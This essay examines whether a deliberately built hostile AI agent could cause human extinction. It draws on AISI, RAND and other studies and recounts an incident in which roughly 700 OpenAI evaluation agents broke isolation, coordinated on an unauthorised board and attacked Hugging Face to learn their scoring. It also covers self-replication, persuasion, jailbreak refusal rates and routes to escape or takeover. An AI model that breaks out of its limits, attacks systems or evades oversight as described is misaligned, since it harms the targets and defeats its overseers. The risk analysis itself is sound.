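From 11 to 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for download. It is the largest known attack by AI agents that no human directed, and it took place outside a simulation. Nobody had told the agents to harm anyone. METR's independent investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents, supposedly isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

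METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation would score them. In terms of the earlier blackout example, the harm was a side effect. The agents attacked a real company because they expected the attack to help them get this information, and they would have had no reason to continue once they had it.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, written within days of the news, said Hugging Face had fended off the agents' attack with considerable effort and the help of open-weight models. But METR's later investigation found that the agents had broken in.

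Even so, the incident is relevant to hostile agents because hundreds of copies coordinated for days without a human organiser, whereas ChaosGPT could not get a single assistant to cooperate. OpenAI, one of the best-equipped AI developers in the world, also had full access to the agents' records, yet it identified its own agents as the likely attackers only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. Investigators tracing an agent on private machines might need much longer.

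OpenAI could at least contain the agents once it knew, because it controlled the models they ran on. The owner of a hostile agent would try to keep it running. But those earlier agents also had a great deal of computing power, which a lone extremist would have to buy or steal.

### Surviving and spreading

To survive without its owner, an agent must keep its program running, pay for computers or break into them, and start new copies before someone removes the old ones. AISI has tested such skills in controlled environments, and success rates in its self-replication tests rose from under 5 per cent to over 60 per cent in two years. These environments leave out much of what would stop an agent on the open internet, such as a hosting company investigating a strange bill or a bank freezing an account.

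An agent's ability to spread depends heavily on where its model runs. If a company hosts the model, the agent can copy only its scaffold, notes and passwords. All the copies send their requests to that company, which can cut them off together if it recognises them. An agent that runs on downloaded weights can copy the model as well, and no single company can stop every copy.

Size is an obstacle for the strongest open-weight models, mostly because few computers can run them. At four bits per parameter, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would take up about 1.4 terabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer in a little over three hours. Finding a computer with enough fast memory to run the model is much harder, and such machines are expensive enough that their owners would notice a stranger using them. A smaller model could run undetected on many more computers but would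 be less capable.

Whether the copies multiply or die out depends on R, the average number of lasting copies that one copy sets up before defenders remove it. If R is 0.6, a single agent leads to an average of 1 / (1 − 0.6) = 2.5 copies in all, including itself, before the line ends. If R is 1.2, the expected number of copies grows by a fifth with each generation and is about 38 times larger after 20 generations. AISI's 60 per cent is a success rate on tests and is weak evidence about R, which depends as much on how quickly defenders act as on the agent's skill.

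An agent does not need to spread widely to be dangerous. One well-hidden copy running on a paid account may last longer than a thousand copies that break into other people's machines, because each break-in risks discovery.

### Influence over people and laboratory work

Hendrycks and colleagues did not list persuasion among ChaosGPT's missing abilities, but it was plainly not good at it, since its account had only 19 followers. Current systems are far more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

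The donations are the more useful result here, because a hostile agent would need money and people willing to do things for it. But donating is a small, lawful favour, and someone who would do it after a friendly conversation might well refuse to handle a dangerous substance or hide a delivery from the police. An agent could try to avoid refusals by dividing a job into harmless-looking errands for people who never meet, so that it would need to deceive each of them only a little.

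Evidence on laboratory work is much less alarming. Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial in which novices attempted a sequence of laboratory tasks. Of those with AI help, 5.2 per cent completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6 per cent of those without. So few people finished in either group that the difference means little. Still, the trial provides no evidence that AI turned novices into competent laboratory workers.

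Written tests give a different impression. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that models now exceed its expert baseline on open-ended chemistry and biology questions by up to 60 per cent, and can increasingly help people with laboratory work in real time. Both findings can be true, because good answers don't give a beginner manual skill or the judgement to notice that a culture looks wrong. Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme failed partly because it lacked that kind of practical skill.

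Hong and colleagues tested models from mid-2025, so newer ones may help more. Their trial also included only novices. A hostile agent with money might try to hire an experienced technician and lie about the purpose of the work. Its ability to persuade would then matter more than its laboratory advice.

### From test results to a hostile agent

These results show what models can do when somebody has removed their safeguards and given them a clear task. A hostile agent would usually lack at least one of these advantages.

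The strongest models are hosted and refuse many harmful requests. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in its tests of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of getting through, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 59 per cent of the time, but in practice a request that fails once will often fail again for the same reason. OpenAI also monitors across conversations and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky, so repeated attempts would draw attention.

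Someone can avoid all this by using an open-weight model, though it will be weaker. The American centre CAISI found that the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 would help an agent develop exploits even with the model's safeguards in place. Someone building a hostile agent on it might not have to remove any refusals for that part of the work. But agreeing to attack a computer in a test is very different from working steadily towards human extinction, and training a model to pursue that goal can make it less capable, as happened to the Llama model that researchers trained as a saboteur.

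Most tests are also short and have answers that anyone can check. An agent on Zero Energy either has the administrator's password or doesn't. When an attempt fails, it can try something else, and trying again is extremely valuable. Imagine a plan of ten stages, each with a 50 per cent chance of success:

- With one attempt at each stage, the chance of completing the plan is 0.5^10, or about 0.1 per cent.
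- With up to seven attempts at each stage, it is (1 − 0.5^7)^10, or about 92 per cent.

The second figure rests on three assumptions: attempts are independent, a failed attempt does no damage, and the agent can tell when a stage has failed. If the agent wrongly believes that a stage has succeeded, it moves on without using the extra attempts.

An agent trying to destroy humanity would get good feedback at some stages of its plan and almost none at others. It could check its bank balance, confirm that a stolen password works, or see whether a new copy of itself is running. But it couldn't rehearse killing everyone, and small trials of a lethal method could alert its intended victims. The agent might therefore be very good at gathering resources for months and then fail at the attack itself, which no one had ever practised.

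AISI's ranges also did not realistically penalize agents for being noticed, whereas a hostile agent that set off one alarm could lose everything it had built. The Hugging Face incident suggests that agents can sometimes act for days before their operator understands what they are doing, but those agents were not hiding from a worldwide search, as an agent known to be trying to kill everyone would have to.

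Test results can also underestimate a hostile agent. Testers stop at a fixed limit, and AISI found that performance on The Last Ones was still rising at its limit of 100 million tokens. A patient owner could let the agent use more tokens, run many copies at once, or step in when it got stuck. An agent that needs to succeed against only one of thousands of poorly defended targets can tolerate a failure rate that would count as a poor test result.

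### How far behind open-weight models are

The best models are hosted, so how soon someone could build a highly capable hostile agent depends partly on how quickly open-weight models catch up. AISI compared two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier hosted models and estimated that open-weight models trail by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Epoch AI estimates a lag of about 4 months in general ability.

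Claude Mythos Preview first completed The Last Ones in April 2026. Adding 4 to 7 months gives a date between August and November 2026 for the first open-weight model to do the same. Kimi K3 completed this network attack sooner, in July, about three months after Mythos Preview and shortly before Moonshot AI published the model's weights. UK AISI and CAISI reported that it succeeded in one of ten attempts.

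One success is a low bar. The table shows how the three open-weight models compared.

| Open-weight model | Separate cyber tasks | Average progress on The Last Ones | Estimated cost of a 100-million-token run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Similar to Claude Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | Step 11 of 32 | $46 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier | $1.19 |
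| Kimi K3 | Not tested | Step 17 of 32 | Not reported |

The best American models reached step 28.5 on average. Two equally good models could easily have produced Kimi K3's single success and Mythos Preview's original three. A model that succeeds 20 per cent of the time would get exactly one success in ten attempts 27 per cent of the time, and exactly three 20 per cent of the time. But the difference in average progress is large, and Kimi K3 was also worse at developing exploits. It never ran code of its choice on the target in 41 tasks, while the best models did so in 20 of them. Kimi K3 was still well behind by these measures, so August to November may have been a reasonable forecast for a model as reliable as Mythos Preview.

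AISI had cautioned against this kind of forecast. It calculated the lag using hosted models released before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which brought some of the largest jumps in cyber ability AISI had seen. It said it could not predict from its results whether open-weight models would repeat those jumps.

The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3's hacking might lag behind its other skills because Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests. An American official has accused Moonshot AI of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's model Fable, and outputs collected this way would contain few examples of the best hacking. If that explanation is right, safeguards on hosted models also slow the spread of dangerous skills to open-weight ones. But it rests on an allegation, and Kimi K3 may just have had less training in hacking.

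Running costs are unlikely to deter many people. At the rate of GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy, an agent running continuously for 30 days would use about 3.4 billion tokens. By AISI's estimates, that would cost roughly $7,900 with GPT-6.2 Astra, $1,600 with GLM-5.2 and $41 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The cheaper models would achieve less with the same number of tokens. The estimates for the open-weight models are based on the developers' advertised prices, and an owner who paid a developer to run the model would give up the privacy that makes open weights attractive. Buying enough hardware to run a very large model at home would cost far more.

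According to Help Net Security, the NCSC assumes that open-weight models lag the leading models by 4 to 6 months, and it expects open-weight models with GPT-6 Astra's level of hacking ability to become available during 2027. Astra came out in September 2026, so that lag would put the earliest of them between January and March. Until then, a person who wanted that ability in a hostile agent would have to defeat OpenAI's safeguards for as long as the agent ran, or steal the model's weights.

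## Whether a capable hostile agent could destroy humanity

An agent with GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability could do enormous damage, but killing everyone is much harder than taking over computer networks. If an agent killed 99 per cent of the world's 8 billion people, 80 million would still be alive, roughly the population of Germany. A hostile agent may aim to ruin humanity permanently rather than to kill every last person, in which case those deaths would achieve its goal only if the survivors could never rebuild.

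### RAND's search for a route to extinction

In May 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute with a long history of work on nuclear strategy, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer proposed the study and worked on it with an engineer and a mathematician. As he describes in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American, they started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. That question suits the case of a hostile agent, because its maker has already supplied the intention.

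Vermeer's team looked at nuclear war, pathogens and deliberate changes to the climate. They judged that even if an AI managed to launch all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would most likely leave survivors. There are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.

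Pathogens were harder to dismiss. Vermeer thinks a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave about 800,000 alive, and it would have to kill more than 99.99995 per cent to leave fewer than 4,000. Communities would also isolate themselves once they understood the danger, and the AI would have to reach each of them. The report's researchers could not tell whether extinction by this route was likely, but said they "cannot rule out the possibility", according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*.

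Ordinary global warming would not kill everyone, since people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and enough of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable. The RAND report calls this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but finds it unclear what AI would contribute. Whoever tried it would have to hide a very large industry from international monitoring.

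Vermeer lists four things that an AI would need in order to cause extinction by any of these routes:

- the objective of causing extinction;
- control of the physical systems that create the threat;
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it is doing for long enough;
- the ability to carry on without people to maintain it.

One researcher expects a hostile AI to fail unless it has the goal of destroying humanity, can persuade people, can break into industrial systems, and can operate without human maintainers. A person who builds a hostile agent supplies the goal. Agents have made progress on persuasion and on breaking into simulated industrial systems. The need for human maintainers is probably the largest obstacle today, because no published test comes close to showing that an agent could keep power stations and data centres running by itself.

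RAND's findings are firmer about some routes to extinction than about whether a capable hostile agent could destroy humanity at all. The conclusion on nuclear weapons depends on how many warheads exist and what they can do, which a more intelligent AI would not change. But the report mostly examines each route separately. It acknowledges that a capable adversary might combine methods, and that a small surviving population would be much more vulnerable to later natural disasters.

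The campaign group Existential Risk Observatory replied in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*. The group objects that RAND tried to guess the plans of something much smarter than its researchers, and gave no reason why such an AI would keep to three methods. It mainly argues that an AI could take control first and kill people later, by any means and over any length of time. Taking control may require few deaths. In 1940 the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, about 0.01 per cent of the Dutch population, and the Netherlands surrendered.

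That comparison is a better fit for an AI that wants to rule than for one that wants everyone dead. Most Dutch people could expect to live through an occupation. People who knew that an agent meant to kill them all would have nothing to gain by surrendering, so a hostile agent would have to conceal its aim until nobody could resist. One commenter also objected that the reply had changed the question, because RAND had chosen to study methods of killing everyone, not loss of control. The objection is fair, but the reply still identifies a gap in the study, because an agent that had secured lasting control could fail many times and try again.

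### Hostile and indifferent agents

RAND concluded that extinction by the three routes it examined would not be plausible unless an actor was intentionally seeking it. Intent matters because an indifferent agent, unlike a hostile one, kills people only when they are in the way of something else it wants, such as computing power.

Suppose that reaching the next group of survivors would cost an agent *c*, and that leaving them alone would cost it *r* on average, because they might interfere with its plans. An indifferent agent attacks only if

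r > c

A hostile agent also places a value *v* on their deaths, so it attacks if

r + v > c

For a few hundred people on a remote island, *r* is close to zero, and an indifferent agent would leave them alone. For an agent whose goal is extinction, *v* may be higher for those islanders than for anyone else, because the agent fails completely if they live. An indifferent agent could still kill everyone as a side effect, for example by gradually taking over all the land and energy that people need. RAND did not examine that possibility, so its finding about intent does not cover every way AI might end humanity.

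People would also have little to bargain with, since nothing they could offer a hostile agent would be worth more to it than their deaths. An indifferent agent, such as the self-preserving one a successionist might build, could have reason to keep a truce, and people could threaten to destroy what it had built if it attacked. Negotiation might work better if the hostile agent were only playing a villain, because someone might talk it out of the role.

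In other ways a hostile goal is a serious handicap. A useful AI gets money, data and access because people want it to have them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how companies and armies might come to depend on such systems so heavily that switching them off would be ruinous. Nobody would willingly depend on an agent that was trying to kill them. It could pose as an ordinary assistant, but then it would have to compete with real ones and keep up the pretence for years.

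A hostile agent would also have few defenders once people knew its goal. If an AI that was merely indifferent to humans made its owner rich, the owner might argue that reports of harm were exaggerated. But rival companies and governments would all have a reason to shut down an agent known to be working towards human extinction. A few people who want AI to replace humanity, or who want humanity dead, might still help it.

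An agent that only wants people dead can accept its own end, so unlike an AI that wants to run factories for a million years, it does not need a lasting replacement for human labour. But it does have to keep running until the last person dies. According to RAND's report, once enough people had died, the infrastructure that AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down". The engineers who keep the electricity on live in connected, crowded places that a disaster would hit early, while the last survivors would probably be somewhere remote. The agent would therefore have to kill nearly everyone at once, or have machines that could carry on the work without people.

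### The argument that friendly AI will stop hostile AI

Many people who accept that someone might build a hostile agent expect better AI to defeat it. In *Scrutinizing Meta's Top AI Scientist*, the journalist Billy Perrigo asked Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, what would happen if a person with an urge to dominate programmed that goal into an AI. LeCun replied that it would be "my good AI against your bad AI". He said smarter, good AIs would take down badly behaved ones, whether designers had made them that way by mistake or on purpose, and compared the good AIs to police and armies.

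LeCun had made an earlier version of the argument, which Muehlhauser quotes. He imagined one person building a malevolent general AI and another building a specialised AI whose only purpose was to destroy it. He wrote that, with equal computing power, the specialist should win because its opponent would have to use some of its resources to take over the world. LeCun marked the passage as not really serious, but it shows an assumption in his later answer, that defending against an attack takes no more resources than making one.

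The argument needs four premises:

1. Defenders have better models and more computing power than the attacker.
2. They notice the attack in time.
3. Their advantage is large enough to cover any extra cost of defence.
4. The defence reaches the people and machines that need it.

If the attacker has resources *A*, the defenders have *D*, and stopping an attack costs *k* times as much as carrying it out, the defenders can afford to stop it when

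D > kA

Defenders with a hundred times the attacker's resources can stop an attack even if stopping it takes up to a hundred times the resources needed to launch it. LeCun's argument can therefore hold even if attacking is easier than defending, but only up to that ratio.

The first premise is well supported for now. Companies and governments have far more computing power than a lone extremist, and the best open-weight models trail hosted ones by several months. The policies LeCun favors would reduce that lead. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he calls the concentration of power in proprietary AI a much bigger danger than everything else, and opposes keeping AI "under lock and key" for security reasons. If developers published their best models, attackers would have them too, and defenders would have to rely on their greater computing power. The comparison with police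 would then also be less reassuring, because police rely partly on being better armed than most of the people they arrest.

The second premise is weaker. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI took a week to identify its own agents as the likely attackers, even though it had the agents' records.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang dispute the third premise. They argue that attackers have large advantages in both biological attacks and attacks on critical infrastructure, because an attacker needs to find only one weakness that defenders have overlooked. They compare the problem to the Strategic Defense Initiative, an American project begun in the 1980s to intercept nuclear missiles, which never produced the impermeable shield its supporters wanted despite heavy spending. Their argument applies to some kinds of attack more than others.

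#### Against a cyberattack

LeCun's argument is stronger for software than for most other targets. Defenders can use the strongest models to find flaws before attackers do, and a company can send one repair to millions of machines. Browsers such as Chrome receive frequent updates. But the operators of power grids and water systems sometimes leave software unrepaired for years, a delay that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call "patch lag". They do this because they cannot interrupt the service, need old programs to work together, or bought the software from a company that no longer exists.

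Suppose that the leading hosted models can find a software flaw six months before open-weight models can. An attacker who uses open-weight models could then exploit the flaw only on machines that take more than six months to repair. A browser repaired within a week would be safe from that attacker, but a water system that took two years to repair would be exposed for 18 months. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that somebody uses the best model to search the water system's software as soon as that model is available.

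Even a very successful cyberattack would fall well short of causing extinction. It would kill mainly by cutting off electricity, water and other services, so it would least affect people who already live without them. Hendrycks and his co-authors warn that large power transformers can take years to replace. A long blackout across several countries could kill enormous numbers of people, but other countries could send help, and engineers could disconnect damaged systems and rebuild.

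#### Against a pandemic

A pandemic is much harder to defend against, because computing power alone is not enough. An AI might design a vaccine quickly, but people would still have to test, manufacture and deliver it while the disease spread.

If infections double every five days, waiting *T* days multiplies them by

2^(T/5)

If infections double every five days, a delay of 100 days multiplies them by about a million, though in reality growth would slow as people changed their behaviour and the disease ran out of people to infect. At the same rate, acting 20 days sooner would leave a sixteenth as many infections to deal with. AI that monitored hospital reports for unusual illnesses could therefore help a great deal, even if it did nothing to speed up vaccines. People could also begin to isolate themselves within days, without any new invention.

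Friendly AI might thus fail to prevent millions of deaths from a pandemic and still help to prevent extinction. For mass harm, the attacker needs to find only one weakness. Extinction reverses this advantage, because the attacker must reach every community that could rebuild, and humanity survives if any one of them holds out. If there are *m* such communities and each has a chance *s* of surviving, the chance that all of them die is

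(1 − s)^m

If each of 100 communities has a 5 per cent chance of surviving, and their fates are independent, the chance of extinction is about 0.6 per cent. If they all survive or die together, for example because they rely on the same protection, it is 95 per cent. The variety of places and ways in which people live may therefore matter more than the average quality of their defences.

### Whether one agent would be enough

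*Superintelligence Strategy* claims that one person could cause a loss of control by releasing a single capable agent without safeguards. The paper calls ChaosGPT "impotent" but says it hints at what a more sophisticated system might attempt. It notes that North Korea has stolen billions through hacking and cryptocurrency theft, and suggests that an agent could do the same, copy itself to scattered data centres and blackmail its opponents. In the paper's simplest scenario, the agent takes over humanoid robots, uses them in a biological attack and later rebuilds the infrastructure under its own control.

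They are right that the number of agents launched is not much of a limit, since one agent that can copy itself could become thousands. But the scenario leaves out most of the resistance an agent would meet, including from the defenders' own agents. It also requires robots far more common and capable than those of 2025, which they themselves call rudimentary.

A single agent would be most likely to succeed if it were far more capable than anything the defenders had. A person who runs downloaded weights usually starts with a weaker model than the defenders have. The agent would have a better chance if an employee released, or a thief stole, a developer's newest model before others had caught up. It would also have a better chance if it could improve itself faster than defenders could respond, but this would require a great deal of computing power, which is easier to notice than a program on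 a home computer.

### Barriers to a deliberate operator

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) mentions kill switches as one way to stop rogue agents. A switch controlled by a hostile agent's owner is of little use, because the owner wants the agent to continue, so the useful barriers are those that other people control.

| Barrier | How it could stop the operator | After the operator has downloaded the weights |
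|---|---|---|
| Account closure | The company that hosts the model cuts off access | No longer stops the model, but banks, email providers and server companies can still close accounts |
| Restricted access to the strongest cyber models | The developer gives full hacking ability only to customers it has checked | Works only until someone publishes or steals weights of similar ability |
| DNA-synthesis screening | Companies that make DNA to order refuse orders for known pathogens | Still works, because the agent needs a physical product |
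| Control of computing power | Governments track advanced chips, and companies check who rents them | Works for very large models, but hardly for those that run on home computers |
| Criminal law | Police arrest the operator and any helpers | Still works against people, but does not stop an agent that is already running |

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang compare AI chips to uranium, the scarce ingredient that governments watched to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. They want states to monitor shipments, keep inventories and build in features that report a chip's location. These measures would do more against a small hostile state or a rich cult than against one person, who might need only a few chips. Checks by the companies that rent out computers matter more against an individual who wants to run the largest open-weight models.

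DNA-synthesis screening is a valuable barrier between a plan on a computer and a biological weapon because it does not depend on which model the agent uses or whether that model refuses. It protects people only to the extent that suppliers apply it and recognise dangerous orders, and it does not prevent cyberattacks.

The threat of prison would do little to deter someone like Guy Edward Bartkus, the Palm Springs bomber, who died in his own attack. Law enforcement could still deter or expose accomplices, including technicians or couriers the agent hired. Arresting the owner early would also stop an agent that ran only on his home computers. But police would have to know the agent existed, and prosecutors might struggle to distinguish a serious attempt from a joke, which ChaosGPT may have been.

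Barriers that usually fail can still be a good defence if an agent has to get past them many times. Suppose a plan requires 30 dealings with banks, suppliers and hired helpers, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of exposing it. The chance of completing all 30 unnoticed is 0.95^30, or about 21 per cent. A careful agent would try to reduce the number of dealings or make them safer. Even so, ordinary suspicion in shops, banks and laboratories would help to protect people from an agent whose weights nobody could withdraw from circulation.

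### Gary Marcus and the sceptics' case

The sceptics' best argument is that humanity is very hard to kill completely. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, made it in May 2025, telling the podcast host Liron Shapira that extinction through AI was unlikely. His reasons, as he recalls in *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically*, were that people are genetically diverse, live all over the world and are remarkably resourceful. He thought AI was unlikely to be malicious any time soon and worried more about people misusing it. If someone made a biological weapon at home, he expected that others could eventually stop them, perhaps after a lot of damage but long before everyone was dead.

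Two months later Marcus raised his "p(doom)", his estimate of the chance that AI will destroy humanity, to about 3 per cent. He did so because he was worried about the power of one person, Elon Musk, not because he had learned of a new way to kill everyone. He pointed to Musk's wealth and political influence, his ambition to build tens of billions of robots, and his company xAI's failure to stop its model Grok from producing antisemitic and sexually violent text. Marcus was also alarmed by Musk's remark at the launch of Grok 4 that he was somewhat reconciled to a bad outcome.

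Marcus feared that such a person might accidentally launch and spread an AI that did great harm, "deliberately or otherwise". He did not claim that Musk wanted humanity dead, so this is a different danger from a hostile agent. But it exposes a weakness in arguments based only on isolated extremists, because someone who already controlled robots, computers and a large communications network would not face most of the barriers that stop a lone attacker.

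Marcus still thought humanity would probably survive. He put the chance of Musk having a billion robots within the decade near zero, and thought Grok was hardly smart enough to plan world domination. Models have since become much better at long tasks and hacking, which weakens his argument about Grok's limits. His points about human diversity and dispersal remain as strong as before, and RAND's calculations support them.

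LeCun is more dismissive, and TIME reports that he calls the claim of an existential risk from AI "preposterous". More modest scepticism has better support. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as Axios summarises it, found that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. To do so, they would have to improve greatly at long-term planning, hiding their actions, evading oversight, reaching real-world systems and resisting shutdown. That assessment came before the attack on Hugging Face, in which agents did some of these things for three days. It still seems right about lasting control, since OpenAI contained the agents once it had identified them.

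Nobody can check estimates like Marcus's 3 per cent against past cases. ÓhÉigeartaigh explains in *Extinction of the human species* that extinction would require events that have been very unlikely historically or have never happened, which leaves deep uncertainty about how to study it. Marcus's figure is useful mainly for showing which facts changed his mind.

### How experts rank deliberate harm

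The 272 experts surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* rated deliberate mass harm as a somewhat greater danger than AI pursuing its own goals. They answered in three rounds between September and November 2025. After each round, they saw the group's ratings and reasons and could change their answers. The table gives their average estimates of the chance that each risk would cause a catastrophe by 2030.

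| Risk | If current practices continue | With practical, cost-effective safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 21.0% | 12% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | About 17% | 9% |

The estimates for deliberate harm and for AI pursuing its own goals differ only slightly. The 95 per cent confidence interval for cyberattacks and weapons runs from 15.1 to 27.5 per cent, which includes the estimate for AI's own goals. Experts also rated only the subjects they said they knew, so the two estimates come from partly different groups. When all the experts could choose the three risks that worried them most, 26.8 per cent picked cyberattacks and weapons, more than picked any other risk.

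A hostile agent does not fit neatly into any of these categories. The cyberattacks and weapons category covers people who use AI as a tool, from lone attackers to national weapons programmes. The category for AI's own goals mainly covers systems that act against their designers or users, whereas a hostile agent does what its designer wants. The dangerous capabilities category overlaps with both, because such capabilities can cause harm through either malicious people or misaligned systems.

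The percentages also cover catastrophes far short of extinction, defined as more than 1 million deaths, about 0.01 per cent of humanity, or more than $100 billion in losses, even with no deaths. The researchers note that forecasting tournaments have produced much lower figures, between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent by 2030, partly because they used higher thresholds, such as 800 million deaths. Specialists in a risk also tend to give higher probabilities of extreme outcomes than people with a record of accurate forecasting. Neither set of figures gives a separate estimate of the chance that someone deliberately launches a hostile agent and it succeeds.
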